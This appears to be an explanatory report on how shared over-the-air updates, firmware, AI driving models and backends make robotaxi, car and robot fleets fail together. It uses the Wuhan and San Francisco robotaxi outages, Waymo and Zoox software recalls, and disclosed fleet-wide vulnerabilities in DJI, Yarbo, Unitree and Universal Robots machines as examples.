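# Software updates as a single point of failure for robot, vehicle and drone fleets

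## What do the machines in a fleet share, and how does an update reach them?

A fleet is a set of machines that one vendor or operator maintains through shared software or services. Robotaxis, ordinary cars with a network connection, warehouse robots, delivery drones and military drones can all form fleets. Vendors change how the machines behave by sending them new software, often as an over-the-air update, which arrives over a network without a technician's visit. The system that delivers repairs to every machine also delivers mistakes, and an intruder who gets into it may reach as many machines as the vendor can. Engineers call this a single point of failure, meaning one component whose fault can take down everything that depends on it.

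### How large the fleets are

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Waymo also aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plans.

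The Chinese robotaxi developer Pony.ai has grown faster from a smaller base. The company's announcement, *Pony.ai Targets 3,000 Robotaxis in Over 20 Cities in 2026* (2026), put its fleet at 1,446 vehicles on 25 March 2026, up from fewer than 300 nearly a year before. wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz* reported 2,768 vehicles by the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and driven more than 390 million automated kilometres, but does not give its fleet size.

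Privately owned cars belong in the count too, because the maker keeps changing their software after the sale. The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026) reports that Tesla has delivered more than 10 million vehicles, which is an upper limit on its fleet because some have been scrapped. Tesla (2026) reported 486,532 deliveries for the third quarter alone, or more than 5,000 cars a day, which is more than Waymo's whole fleet. Far fewer Teslas drive themselves. Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026) counted 803 Tesla robotaxis on a Texas public register on 18 October. It also cited 1.74 million active subscriptions, from Tesla's quarterly document, to the company's supervised driving software, which still needs an attentive person at the wheel.

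### The path of one update

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run the brakes, steering, door locks and so on. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at more than 100 per vehicle. Each unit stores firmware, the low-level software that runs its hardware. The paper examines the Unified Software Update Framework (UniSUF), a reference design that Kim Strandberg of Volvo Cars and colleagues introduced in 2021. Carmakers need not follow it exactly, but it details the steps that most update systems go through in some form.

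Suppose a supplier revises the software of an electronic brake unit, an example from Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates. Engineers write the new source code. A build server then translates it into an image, the exact file that the unit's chip will run, and adds libraries that other people wrote. The image therefore usually contains code that nobody at the supplier has read. Engineers then test it on a bench, in simulation and perhaps in a few cars. UniSUF leaves this testing to the supplier and takes in software that has passed it.

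Then the supplier signs the image. A hash function condenses the file *m* into a short fingerprint, *h* = Hash(*m*), which changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. The supplier combines *h* with a secret signing key to produce a signature *s*. The car holds the matching public key, which can recover *h* from *s* but cannot create signatures. The car computes the fingerprint of the received file and installs the file only if the two fingerprints match. Carmakers arrange their keys in a hierarchy, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a study of the tamper-resistant chips that guard keys. The carmaker controls a root key that authorises intermediate keys, and those sign the images. The signature also covers a manifest, a short record of the version, the control unit the image is meant for, and a counter that lets the unit refuse older versions.

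A valid signature lets a car confirm who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the brakes work, and an image that already contained a fault when it was signed still has a valid signature. The scheme protects the fleet only while the signing keys stay secret.

In UniSUF, the carmaker checks the supplier's signature, encrypts the image, adds a second signature and puts the result in a software repository, where each file has its own download address. Meanwhile, the car sends the carmaker a signed readout of its installed software versions. The carmaker's servers compare that readout with the latest releases, list what the car needs, and issue a package that only that car can use. The package holds keys and instructions, expires after a set time, and points to the image in the repository rather than containing it. A thousand cars that need the same brake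 software therefore get different packages but download the same file. Making each package unique stops an attacker from replaying one car's update to another, but a fault in the shared file would still reach every car that installs it.

Twelve separate services on the carmaker's side are involved, and one of them signs for the others. Version 2.1.0 of Uptane instead splits the server side into a repository that holds the images and a "director" that decides which vehicle should install which image, so that an intruder in one does not automatically control the other.

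When the files arrive, the car checks the outer signature before it decrypts anything. How much each control unit verifies depends on its computing power. Uptane 1.1.0 requires full verification from the main unit that receives updates and at least partial verification from the smaller units behind it. Units that can't verify anything are not allowed to receive over-the-air updates. To install the software, a UniSUF car goes into an offline mode, unlocks the control unit and streams the decrypted image into it. Many machines keep the previous image in spare memory in case the new one doesn't start. The counter that keeps attackers from reinstalling an old, flawed version can also make it hard for the vendor to return to the previous image later, so vendors usually release the old code again under a new number.

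The last step is confirmation. Each control unit in an Uptane car signs a report containing the hash of the firmware it now runs, and the main unit gathers the reports into one manifest for the vehicle. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a proposal for making this step more efficient, points out that for a car with 100 control units, the director must verify 100 signatures at every check-in. The vendor learns from these reports only which version each unit has. A car that brakes badly on the new software sends the same report as one that brakes well, so the vendor has to find out about behaviour from driving data, complaints or crashes.

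### What the machines have in common

The update channel is one of four things a fleet can share. It consists of the build servers, the signing keys, the repository, and the software on each machine that fetches and checks new files. A machine that accepts updates must trust this channel more than anything else it connects to, because the channel can replace almost all the software on board.

Machines in a fleet also share firmware and its libraries. All cars of one model year may run the same brake firmware, so a fault in it is present in every car, possibly for years, until some condition triggers it. Fleets from different companies can share code too, as when two carmakers buy the same control unit from one supplier, or two robot makers build on the same open-source middleware (the software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, programs and motors).

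Machines in a fleet increasingly share an AI model as well. One company's robotaxis generally run the same driving model, and some robot makers now use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describes data flows that connect a whole fleet of robots to shared foundation models, which are large models that serve many tasks. Machines that share a model judge situations in the same way, so they also make the same mistakes.

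The backend, finally, is the set of vendor servers that machines contact for commands, data and updates. Machines and staff prove who they are to it with credentials such as passwords, certificates and keys. The backend can change what a machine does faster than the other three can, because it can act without installing anything. A robotaxi, for example, routinely takes its next destination from a server, so whoever controls the server can send it somewhere else. If one staff account or access key opens every vehicle in the fleet, the vehicles share that credential as a point of failure even if they run quite different software.

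Feng and colleagues divide a robot's software stack, meaning everything it runs from firmware to AI model, into layers. The outermost layer contains the update pipeline, cloud-hosted maps and models, fleet data and remote diagnostics. Some updates change only a setting on a server. A car's minimum following distance, for example, may be stored there, and the car picks up a new value at its next check-in, without a new firmware image or a restart. Many teams test such changes less thoroughly because the code stays the same. But the car still behaves differently, and a misplaced decimal point in the following distance can be as dangerous as a bug in the brake code.

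Maps pose a similar problem because they go out of date too quickly for a vendor to run a full test campaign on every revision. Model weights, the numbers that determine what an AI model does, are hard to test for another reason. Nobody can review them by reading them, as they would code, so the vendor has to run the model on a sample of situations and hope that the sample was wide enough. These files need not be treated separately from software. UniSUF includes configurations alongside software files in its list of what a car needs and covers both with the same signatures, although signing a setting does not test it.

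### Cars, factory robots and drones

Connected cars come closest to the pattern above. Hagen and colleagues cite a forecast that 96% of the cars built in 2030 will be connected. Robotaxis depend on the network more than private cars do, since they need it all day for trips and for help from remote staff.

An industrial robot arm is usually run by a controller on a plant network with little or no internet access. Many plants install new controller software by hand, from a laptop or USB stick, during a planned stop. They do so rarely, because a change can halt the line and force them to repeat safety checks. Identical arms in neighbouring plants may therefore run versions that are years apart, which weakens security but also makes them less likely to fail together. A faulty vendor release can still reach these arms by USB stick, only more slowly. UniSUF allows for updating offline cars the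 same way. Humanoid robots may bring over-the-air updates into the factory. Tesla has begun building its Optimus robot on high-volume lines in Fremont, Tesla Mag reports. The company already updates its cars over the air, so it has little reason to send technicians to its robots.

Small civil drones carry an on-board computer, take commands by radio from a ground station and may use mobile networks for longer flights, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026). The survey also finds that there are many manufacturers, with little standardisation in how they secure their systems. Some military units load drone software by cable between flights, while others get frequent revisions from the maker. A drone that flies without any link to its maker may still share all its code with thousands of others.

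### Why vendors want their machines alike

The most obvious reason to keep a fleet uniform is that it reduces testing. A vendor with three hardware versions and four software versions in the field has twelve combinations to test before each release, and a fifth software version raises that to fifteen. Repairs are also faster when all machines run one version, because a single patch fixes a flaw everywhere and nobody has to work out which machines still have it. Waymo wants to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, and would find it hard to maintain several different driving systems while doing so.

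The newest reason to run the same software across a fleet, and perhaps the strongest, is that the machines can learn from each other's experience. A recording of one car at an odd junction can help train the model that all the cars use. 杨 reports that Apollo Go covered about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter of 2026. If a fleet were split between two unrelated models, both could train on the same recordings, but training and testing would have to be paid for twice. The usual result is a monoculture, in which all the machines run the same software.

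### When machines fail together

Failures are correlated when they tend to happen together because of a common cause, such as one fault, one stolen credential or one shared part that can bring down several systems at once. The chance that machines A and B both fail is then greater than the product of their separate chances: P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

Suppose each of 4,000 robotaxis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about four cars fail on a typical day, and more than twenty almost never fail on the same day. If all the failures have a common cause, all 4,000 cars fail together on about one day in a thousand, and none fail on the other days. The average is four failures a day in both cases, so it does not show whether a fleet is at risk of failing all at once.

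Real fleets lie somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often write β for the share of a machine's failures that come from a common cause. The chance of losing the whole fleet in a day is then roughly β times one machine's chance of failing that day. If β is one in a hundred, the whole hypothetical fleet would fail on about one day in 100,000, and adding cars would not reduce that risk. This calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which makes software look safer than it is, because the risk is concentrated around the release dates that vendors choose.

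How machines fail matters as much as how many fail. They may stop, as when cars park where they are or robot arms freeze. This can block streets, shut a plant, or be dangerous when a drone is in the air, and a server outage or a software image that won't start is enough to cause it. Or they may malfunction, meaning they keep moving but do so incorrectly, as when a car brakes late or an arm misjudges a distance.

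The third possibility is redirection, in which the machines carry out someone else's purpose. An accident can stop a fleet or make it malfunction, but it will hardly ever give thousands of machines a coherent new task. That requires someone, or something, that wants the task done and has enough access to the machines and knowledge of them to make them do it. Hagen and colleagues list vehicle hijacking among the possible results of a compromised update process, along with malicious software installation and data theft.

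A bystander cannot always tell what caused a collision. A car's laser sensor can miss an obstacle because an attacker is shining a laser at it or because of an unlucky reflection, as Feng and colleagues note, and the collision looks the same in both cases.

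## What happens when a fleet fails all at once by accident?

Robotaxis provide the clearest examples because they fail in public. In San Francisco in December 2025, and in Wuhan, China, three months later, large numbers of one company's cars stopped in traffic on the same evening. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have also repeatedly had to report driving errors, each present in every car they run, though these failures drew less attention.

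### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars stopped in the road at about 8:57 p.m. on Tuesday 31 March, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Videos showed the cars on main roads and elevated highways with hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes one passenger's account. The car set off jerkily, turned a corner and stopped, and the screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, was told of a network fault, and got out.

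Other passengers didn't dare to get out. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu Guanggu, stuck on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, stayed in the car because of the traffic passing beside it. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. After half an hour a recorded voice blamed a "network issue", and the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. Police reported no injuries, although some videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended stopped robotaxis.

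The number of cars affected is less certain than most headlines suggested. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* traces the figure of "at least 100" to a traffic police officer in a video, and 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) later put it at 80 to 100. The share of the fleet affected is also unclear. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) gives Baidu hundreds of cars in the city, while Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives more than 1,000 as of late 2024. Nobody has published how many cars kept driving that evening.

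### What is known about the cause

The police said they suspected a system failure and were still investigating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that the cars had more likely lost contact with the backend than suffered a fault in their driving software, because so many had stopped together.

By July, 凤凰网科技 was reporting this as fact. It wrote that the cars had lost contact with the cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy", a rule that makes a car bring itself to a safe state when it cannot continue normally. In this case, that meant stopping on the spot. The article gives no source for the claim. Passengers did receive messages about a network fault, which fits the claim, but the system could play the same message for many faults. FintecDaily reported that, as of early September, Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had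 changed.

The time, the place and the mass stop are well established, and the police have given "system failure" as a preliminary finding. A lost connection is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation, and it would still leave open why the connection failed. A crashed server, an expired certificate, a bad change to a setting, a telecoms fault or an intruder could all have cut it. The SOS call that went through within seconds suggests that the phone network was working, at least near that passenger, which would point towards Baidu's own systems. This evidence is weak, since a voice call may take a different route from the car's data.

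Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. Chinese regulators then stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis, begin new test projects or enter new cities. The freeze applied to the whole industry, including Pony.ai, whose cars had kept running normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

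The freeze ended in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026), published on the 23rd. Apollo Go cars returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads. In one of those districts, FintecDaily found users waiting a long time without getting a car.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

In San Francisco, the trigger came from outside the fleet. A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and the traffic lights went dark.

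Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes the car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go. The worker advises the car on the safest action but doesn't steer it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a Saturday power outage, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in already crowded streets.

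Such a system can become overloaded even when no software fails and the staff work as fast as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 cars are driving, each asks for help once every five hours, and the staff on duty can answer 300 requests an hour. The cars send 200 requests an hour, so the staff keep up. In a blackout, each moving car might ask once an hour. Requests jump to 1,000 an hour and a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 300 cars are still moving, because the staff can answer their 300 requests an hour. The other 700 stand in the road, each for more than two hours on average.

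Requests for remote help are normally spread out because cars run into odd junctions independently of one another, so a company can staff for the average plus a margin. The blackout gave every car in the affected area the same reason to request help at the same time. The size of Waymo's margin remains unknown. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

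The most detailed figures come from the US magazine Fast Company, which went through hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to a summary by the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. SFCTA gives 63 manual retrievals, but writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It probably mistook a count of stops for a count of cars, since Axios put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. That would mean an average of more than one and a half long stops per car, though some of the stops will have been cars caught in ordinary jams behind other vehicles.

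The stopped cars also hindered the response to the blackout. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the calls, GSMinfo reports. One caller from the emergency services waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. So the phone line for emergency crews was overloaded at the same time as the remote help desk, probably for the same reason.

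Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted its chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused the service at 6 p.m., but Lurie appears to have learned that only later, and Mawakana confirmed it in writing after 8:24 p.m., according to the messages in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It could clear the roads this way because its cars still had a working link to the backend, which Baidu's cars lacked if the account of a lost connection is right.

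### A safety rule that suits one car

Cars in both cities stopped because they were designed to stop whenever it might be unsafe to continue. This rule makes sense for a single car. A robotaxi that loses its connection in a side street and waits with its hazard lights on is a nuisance, but driving on with a hidden fault would be worse. Engineers can test one car and find this behaviour safe, but that doesn't show what happens when a hundred cars stop within minutes on roads with no hard shoulder and the company has only enough staff to rescue a few.

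This had happened before. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* reports that nearly 60 cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost contact with company servers on 28 June 2022, and that cars had lost contact at least four times since May. The outages left the cars unable to move for long periods. Nearly four years later, Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) gave the same weakness, centralised cloud systems, as the reason robotaxis are so prone to mass shutdowns.

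Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar, thinks the definition of a "minimal risk condition" is partly to blame. SAE J3016, the industry standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, uses the term for the state a car should reach when it can't finish a trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that he has been asking for four years for a minimum that a stop must meet to qualify. His example is San Francisco, where cars stopped in junctions and live traffic lanes. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) also argue in *When Stopping Fails* that stopping is not always the safe fallback.

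The alternative is for the car to drive itself to the roadside before it stops, which Zhu also recommended after Wuhan. China's draft national standard is similar in that it would require the onboard system to cope by itself when the connection fails. But the safest response depends on what has failed. A car that has lost its link to the server still has working cameras and brakes, so it can safely look for a place to park, but if it has lost its cameras, moving at all may be more dangerous than stopping. If a fleet uses one rule for both failures, every car that follows it will make the same mistake in one of them.

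After the blackout, Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It announced fleet-wide updates that give each car information about regional outages, so that it can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks and makes every car depend on the same outage information. An error in that information could affect the whole fleet at once.

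### One driving error in every car

A robotaxi can also malfunction while it keeps driving. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The report includes the percentage of recalled vehicles that have the defect, which may be a few per cent for a badly made part but is 100% for Waymo's shared driving software.

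On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar the whole fleet from faster roads at times and in places with a high risk of flooding. That one car's encounter led to a recall, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022. The final repair was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

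Construction sites on freeways were harder to fix. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 cars. Seven human drivers might also miss the same cones in one day, but they would do so for different reasons, so correcting one driver would not help the others.

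Zoox has reported similar defects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covered 270 of its vehicles, and again all of them had the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covered cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. In June 2026, an empty Zoox met heavy smoke that hid an active emergency scene, braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis.

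These errors appeared in one car at a time, or in a cluster when many cars met the same roadworks or storm, rather than in every car at once. This pattern makes the flaw easy to overlook.

### When the update brings the fault

Waymo's school-bus recall of 2025 began with a software update. The company's cars already had features that kept them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The release of 20 August 2025, deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software as a result sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Neither the old features nor the new prediction method would have been an obvious mistake on its own.

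The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company released a fix in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. All 3,067 cars had the fix before Waymo decided on a formal recall on 2 December. The recall filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

One update had apparently stopped every Waymo robotaxi from running school bus stop signs, but a year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. If it failed, every car still has the fault. NHTSA opened the inquiry because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

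The freeway repair had similar problems. All the cars had new software by 29 June, but incidents in construction zones continued. In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, with no unaffected part of the fleet to exempt. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes.

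Bad updates can also disable ordinary cars. In October 2025 Stellantis, which owns Jeep, sent an over-the-air update to some of its 4xe plug-in hybrids, and owners reported that their cars then lost drive power, in some cases while moving. Stellantis withdrew the update and issued a corrected one. In July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed Windows computers around the world in the same way, but a car that loses power on a motorway puts its occupants in immediate danger.

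How a vendor can recover depends on the source of the fault. After a faulty update, the vendor can usually return to an earlier version that worked. Waymo had no such version for flooded roads because every earlier release had the same flaw, so it had to restrict where its cars drove until it could write better software. Older software would not have helped in San Francisco either, because the cars were following their confirmation rule as written. The remedies there were to change the rule, hire more remote staff or take the cars off the road sooner.

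## Has anyone gained control of a whole fleet?

As far as anyone knows, nobody stopped the cars in Wuhan and San Francisco on purpose. But since early 2025, security researchers have repeatedly found ways to reach large numbers of one company's robots at once, and criminals have used a software company's update service to put malware into cars. In most cases the researchers could see thousands of machines but took control of only one or two, although headlines tend to describe all of these incidents as hijacking.

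### A server that did not check ownership

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to use a game controller to steer his new Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and wrote his own remote-control app. When the app connected, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

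Azdoufal used the genuine security token that proved he owned his vacuum, and DJI's backend accepted it for nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, Fortune (2026) reports. The server checked that he was a customer but not that he owned each machine. Even with flawless firmware, the vacuums would have followed his commands, because they trusted the server.

He could watch live camera feeds, listen through microphones, see floor plans of strangers' homes and drive the robots, which he says he tested with a friend. TechSpot reports that about 6,700 vacuums were exposed, or more than 10,000 devices including DJI's portable power stations. Vacuums and power stations have little software in common, but these shared a vulnerability because they depended on the same backend.

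DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its own staff had found the fault in a routine review in late January. It sent out automatic repairs about two weeks later, on 8 and 10 February, according to Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* (2026). Two other flaws stayed open at first, including one that let someone view a vacuum's video without its PIN. DJI says it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data, and Azdoufal reported the problem instead of exploiting it.

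### One password for every mower

Yarbo makes yard robots that mow lawns, blow leaves and clear snow. In May 2026 Andreas Makris, a German security researcher, showed that he could take control of them over the internet. Every unit had the same administrator password, and if an owner changed it, the next firmware update restored the old one, according to Information Age. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *Hardcoded credentials in Yarbo robot firmware* (2026), covers all firmware up to version 2.3.9. The robots also ran an undocumented remote-access service that came back at every normal start, according to the Austin Hackers Association's advisory *CVE-2026-7413*.

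A shared password makes a large attack almost as easy as a small one. If an attacker needs one day to find a mower's password, getting into 11,000 mowers with different passwords would take about 30 years. If they all have the same password, the one found on the first day works on every mower.

TechSpot reports that Makris could see data from around 11,000 Yarbo devices, roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. An intruder could see the devices' locations, read their owners' email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords, and spy through the cameras, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026).

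While in Germany, Makris also steered a mower in the United States and nearly ran over an editor from The Verge, according to OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026). TechRadar reports that the test took place outside a family home in upstate New York and that the mower weighed 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Malwarebytes writes that Makris had his own mower run him over, but this is probably a garbled account of the same test.

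The emergency stop would not have helped much. Makris told The Verge (2026) that after someone presses the red button on the mower, an intruder can release the stop with another command. Emergency stops on industrial machines usually cut the power directly, whatever the software is doing. If Makris is right, Yarbo's button only signals the computer that the intruder already controls.

Yarbo had responded by 11 May, four days after the vulnerability record was published, but the repair took more than one step. ZeroPath describes a later record, also about credentials in Yarbo's robots, with a two-part fix. Owners could not solve the problem themselves because Yarbo's updates kept restoring the password, so they had to wait for the company to release another update.

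Hookii's mowers had a similar weakness. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that CAI, an AI tool for security testing, found nine vulnerabilities in Hookii's Neomow model, four of them critical. All Hookii robots logged in to the company's message server with identical credentials, and the server's administrator account still had its default password. CAI listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them.

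The real fleet may well be larger than 267, since that figure counts only connected robots. This case is weaker evidence of physical control than the Yarbo test, because being able to send a command doesn't show how a stranger's mower would have responded. But the mower's mobile-network modem bypassed the home network, so a well-configured home firewall would not have kept an intruder out.

### Robots that could infect each other

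The Chinese company Unitree, which sells robot dogs and humanoids, has had several such problems. In 2025 Makris and a colleague, Kevin Finisterre, found that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on its Go1 robot dog without telling buyers. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), outsiders could locate the dogs and watch through their cameras, and could fully control any dog whose owner had not changed the default password. The researchers tested this on each other's dogs. CyberInsider reports that they identified 1,919 units that had connected to the service.

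Unitree told Axios that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for the service and used it to modify data and programs on users' machines. This is poor evidence that criminals used the key, because Unitree named no victims in the statement and may have meant the two researchers.

Unitree cancelled the key two days after the researchers' report, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894*. But another researcher had publicly pointed out the weakness in December 2023, more than a year before Unitree cancelled the key, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

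In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a second flaw, in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. It affected two models of robot dog and two models of humanoid, which all used the same built-in encryption keys, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Anyone within radio range who had the keys could take complete control of a robot. The researchers warned that an infected robot could look for others nearby and infect them without human help. The demonstration they published only restarts the robot.

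They had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed a flaw in the G1 EDU, a version of one of the humanoids. It also involved Bluetooth but had a different cause. This time only Unitree's cloud could unlock a robot's key, but it did so for any customer account, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Like DJI, Unitree had failed to check that the account owned the robot.

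Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot on two G1s in one room. Whether an infection would spread further depends on how many other robots each infected robot infects on average, which epidemiologists call *R*. If *R* is 0.5, an outbreak that starts with one robot dies out after about two infections in total, including the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). If *R* is 2, the number of new infections doubles in every round until no uninfected robots are left in range.

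A test with two robots can't show what *R* would be in practice. It is probably low today, because few places have many of these robots close together, but it could rise above 1 inside a warehouse or on a campus with dozens of them. Even then, Bluetooth's short range would keep the infection on that site unless someone moved a robot or the attacker found another route over the internet, whereas an attack through a backend flaw isn't limited by distance.

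Unitree added the missing ownership check about two months after Laflamme's report and paid him $5,000, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The check blocks the route he demonstrated. The underlying flaws in the robot's firmware are harder to fix, and in late August The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version had fixed them. Laflamme says an intruder could disable collision detection on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (40 kilograms), or tamper with the AI models the robot uses to perceive its surroundings.

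Unitree's robots accept any update file encrypted with the right key, but anyone who examines the robots' software can find the information needed to make that key. A robot therefore can't distinguish Unitree's firmware from an attacker's, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). According to the advisory, there was no publicly documented way to deliver an attacker's file without the owner's knowledge. To reach the whole fleet, an attacker would also have to break into the service that delivers the updates.

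### Factory arms, one plant at a time

In May 2026 Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms that work alongside people, disclosed a flaw that lets an attacker take over an arm's controller without a password. According to Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), the flaw is in every version of the PolyScope 5 operating software before 5.25.1, so all controllers without the fix have the same vulnerability.

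But the arms have no shared server through which an attacker could reach them all. The attacker must first get onto a network that can reach the controller, and the owner must have switched on a particular remote-command service. The company says its robots are not designed for direct access from the internet, and that firewalls usually prevent it.

Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, is less confident about the networks inside factories. She told SecurityWeek, in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, that these networks often have no internal divisions, so getting in may not be difficult. From there, she warned, an attacker could take over an entire fleet of arms and the equipment attached to them. That fleet would belong to a single customer, and an attacker who wanted every Universal Robots arm in the world would have to break into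 each customer's network separately.

This separation also slows the repair. Universal Robots had a corrected version ready when it published the advisory, but each owner has to install it, and plants rarely change controller software, so some factory arms will probably keep the flaw for years. DJI could fix its main security flaw for thousands of vacuums without asking anyone because it controlled the server they all used.

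Universal Robots wrote on 11 May that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had received no reports of attacks using this flaw. CISA's assessment in GCVE's *Command injection in Dashboard Server interface* (2026) also lists exploitation as "none", but technical impact as "total".

### Malware that arrived as an update

In June 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky found malware in car head units, the dashboard computers that run navigation and music. These units ran Android with firmware from a Chinese company, DoFun. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* (2026) reports that DoFun's own update program had installed the malware in every case the company observed. This is the closest of the civilian cases here to a malicious fleet update.

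The update program waits for messages from a server that specify which files to download and install. It can add new programs to the unit as well as replace old ones. The attackers used this function to install a small program with no icon or window, which then downloaded more code from their own servers. The driver did not have to click on anything.

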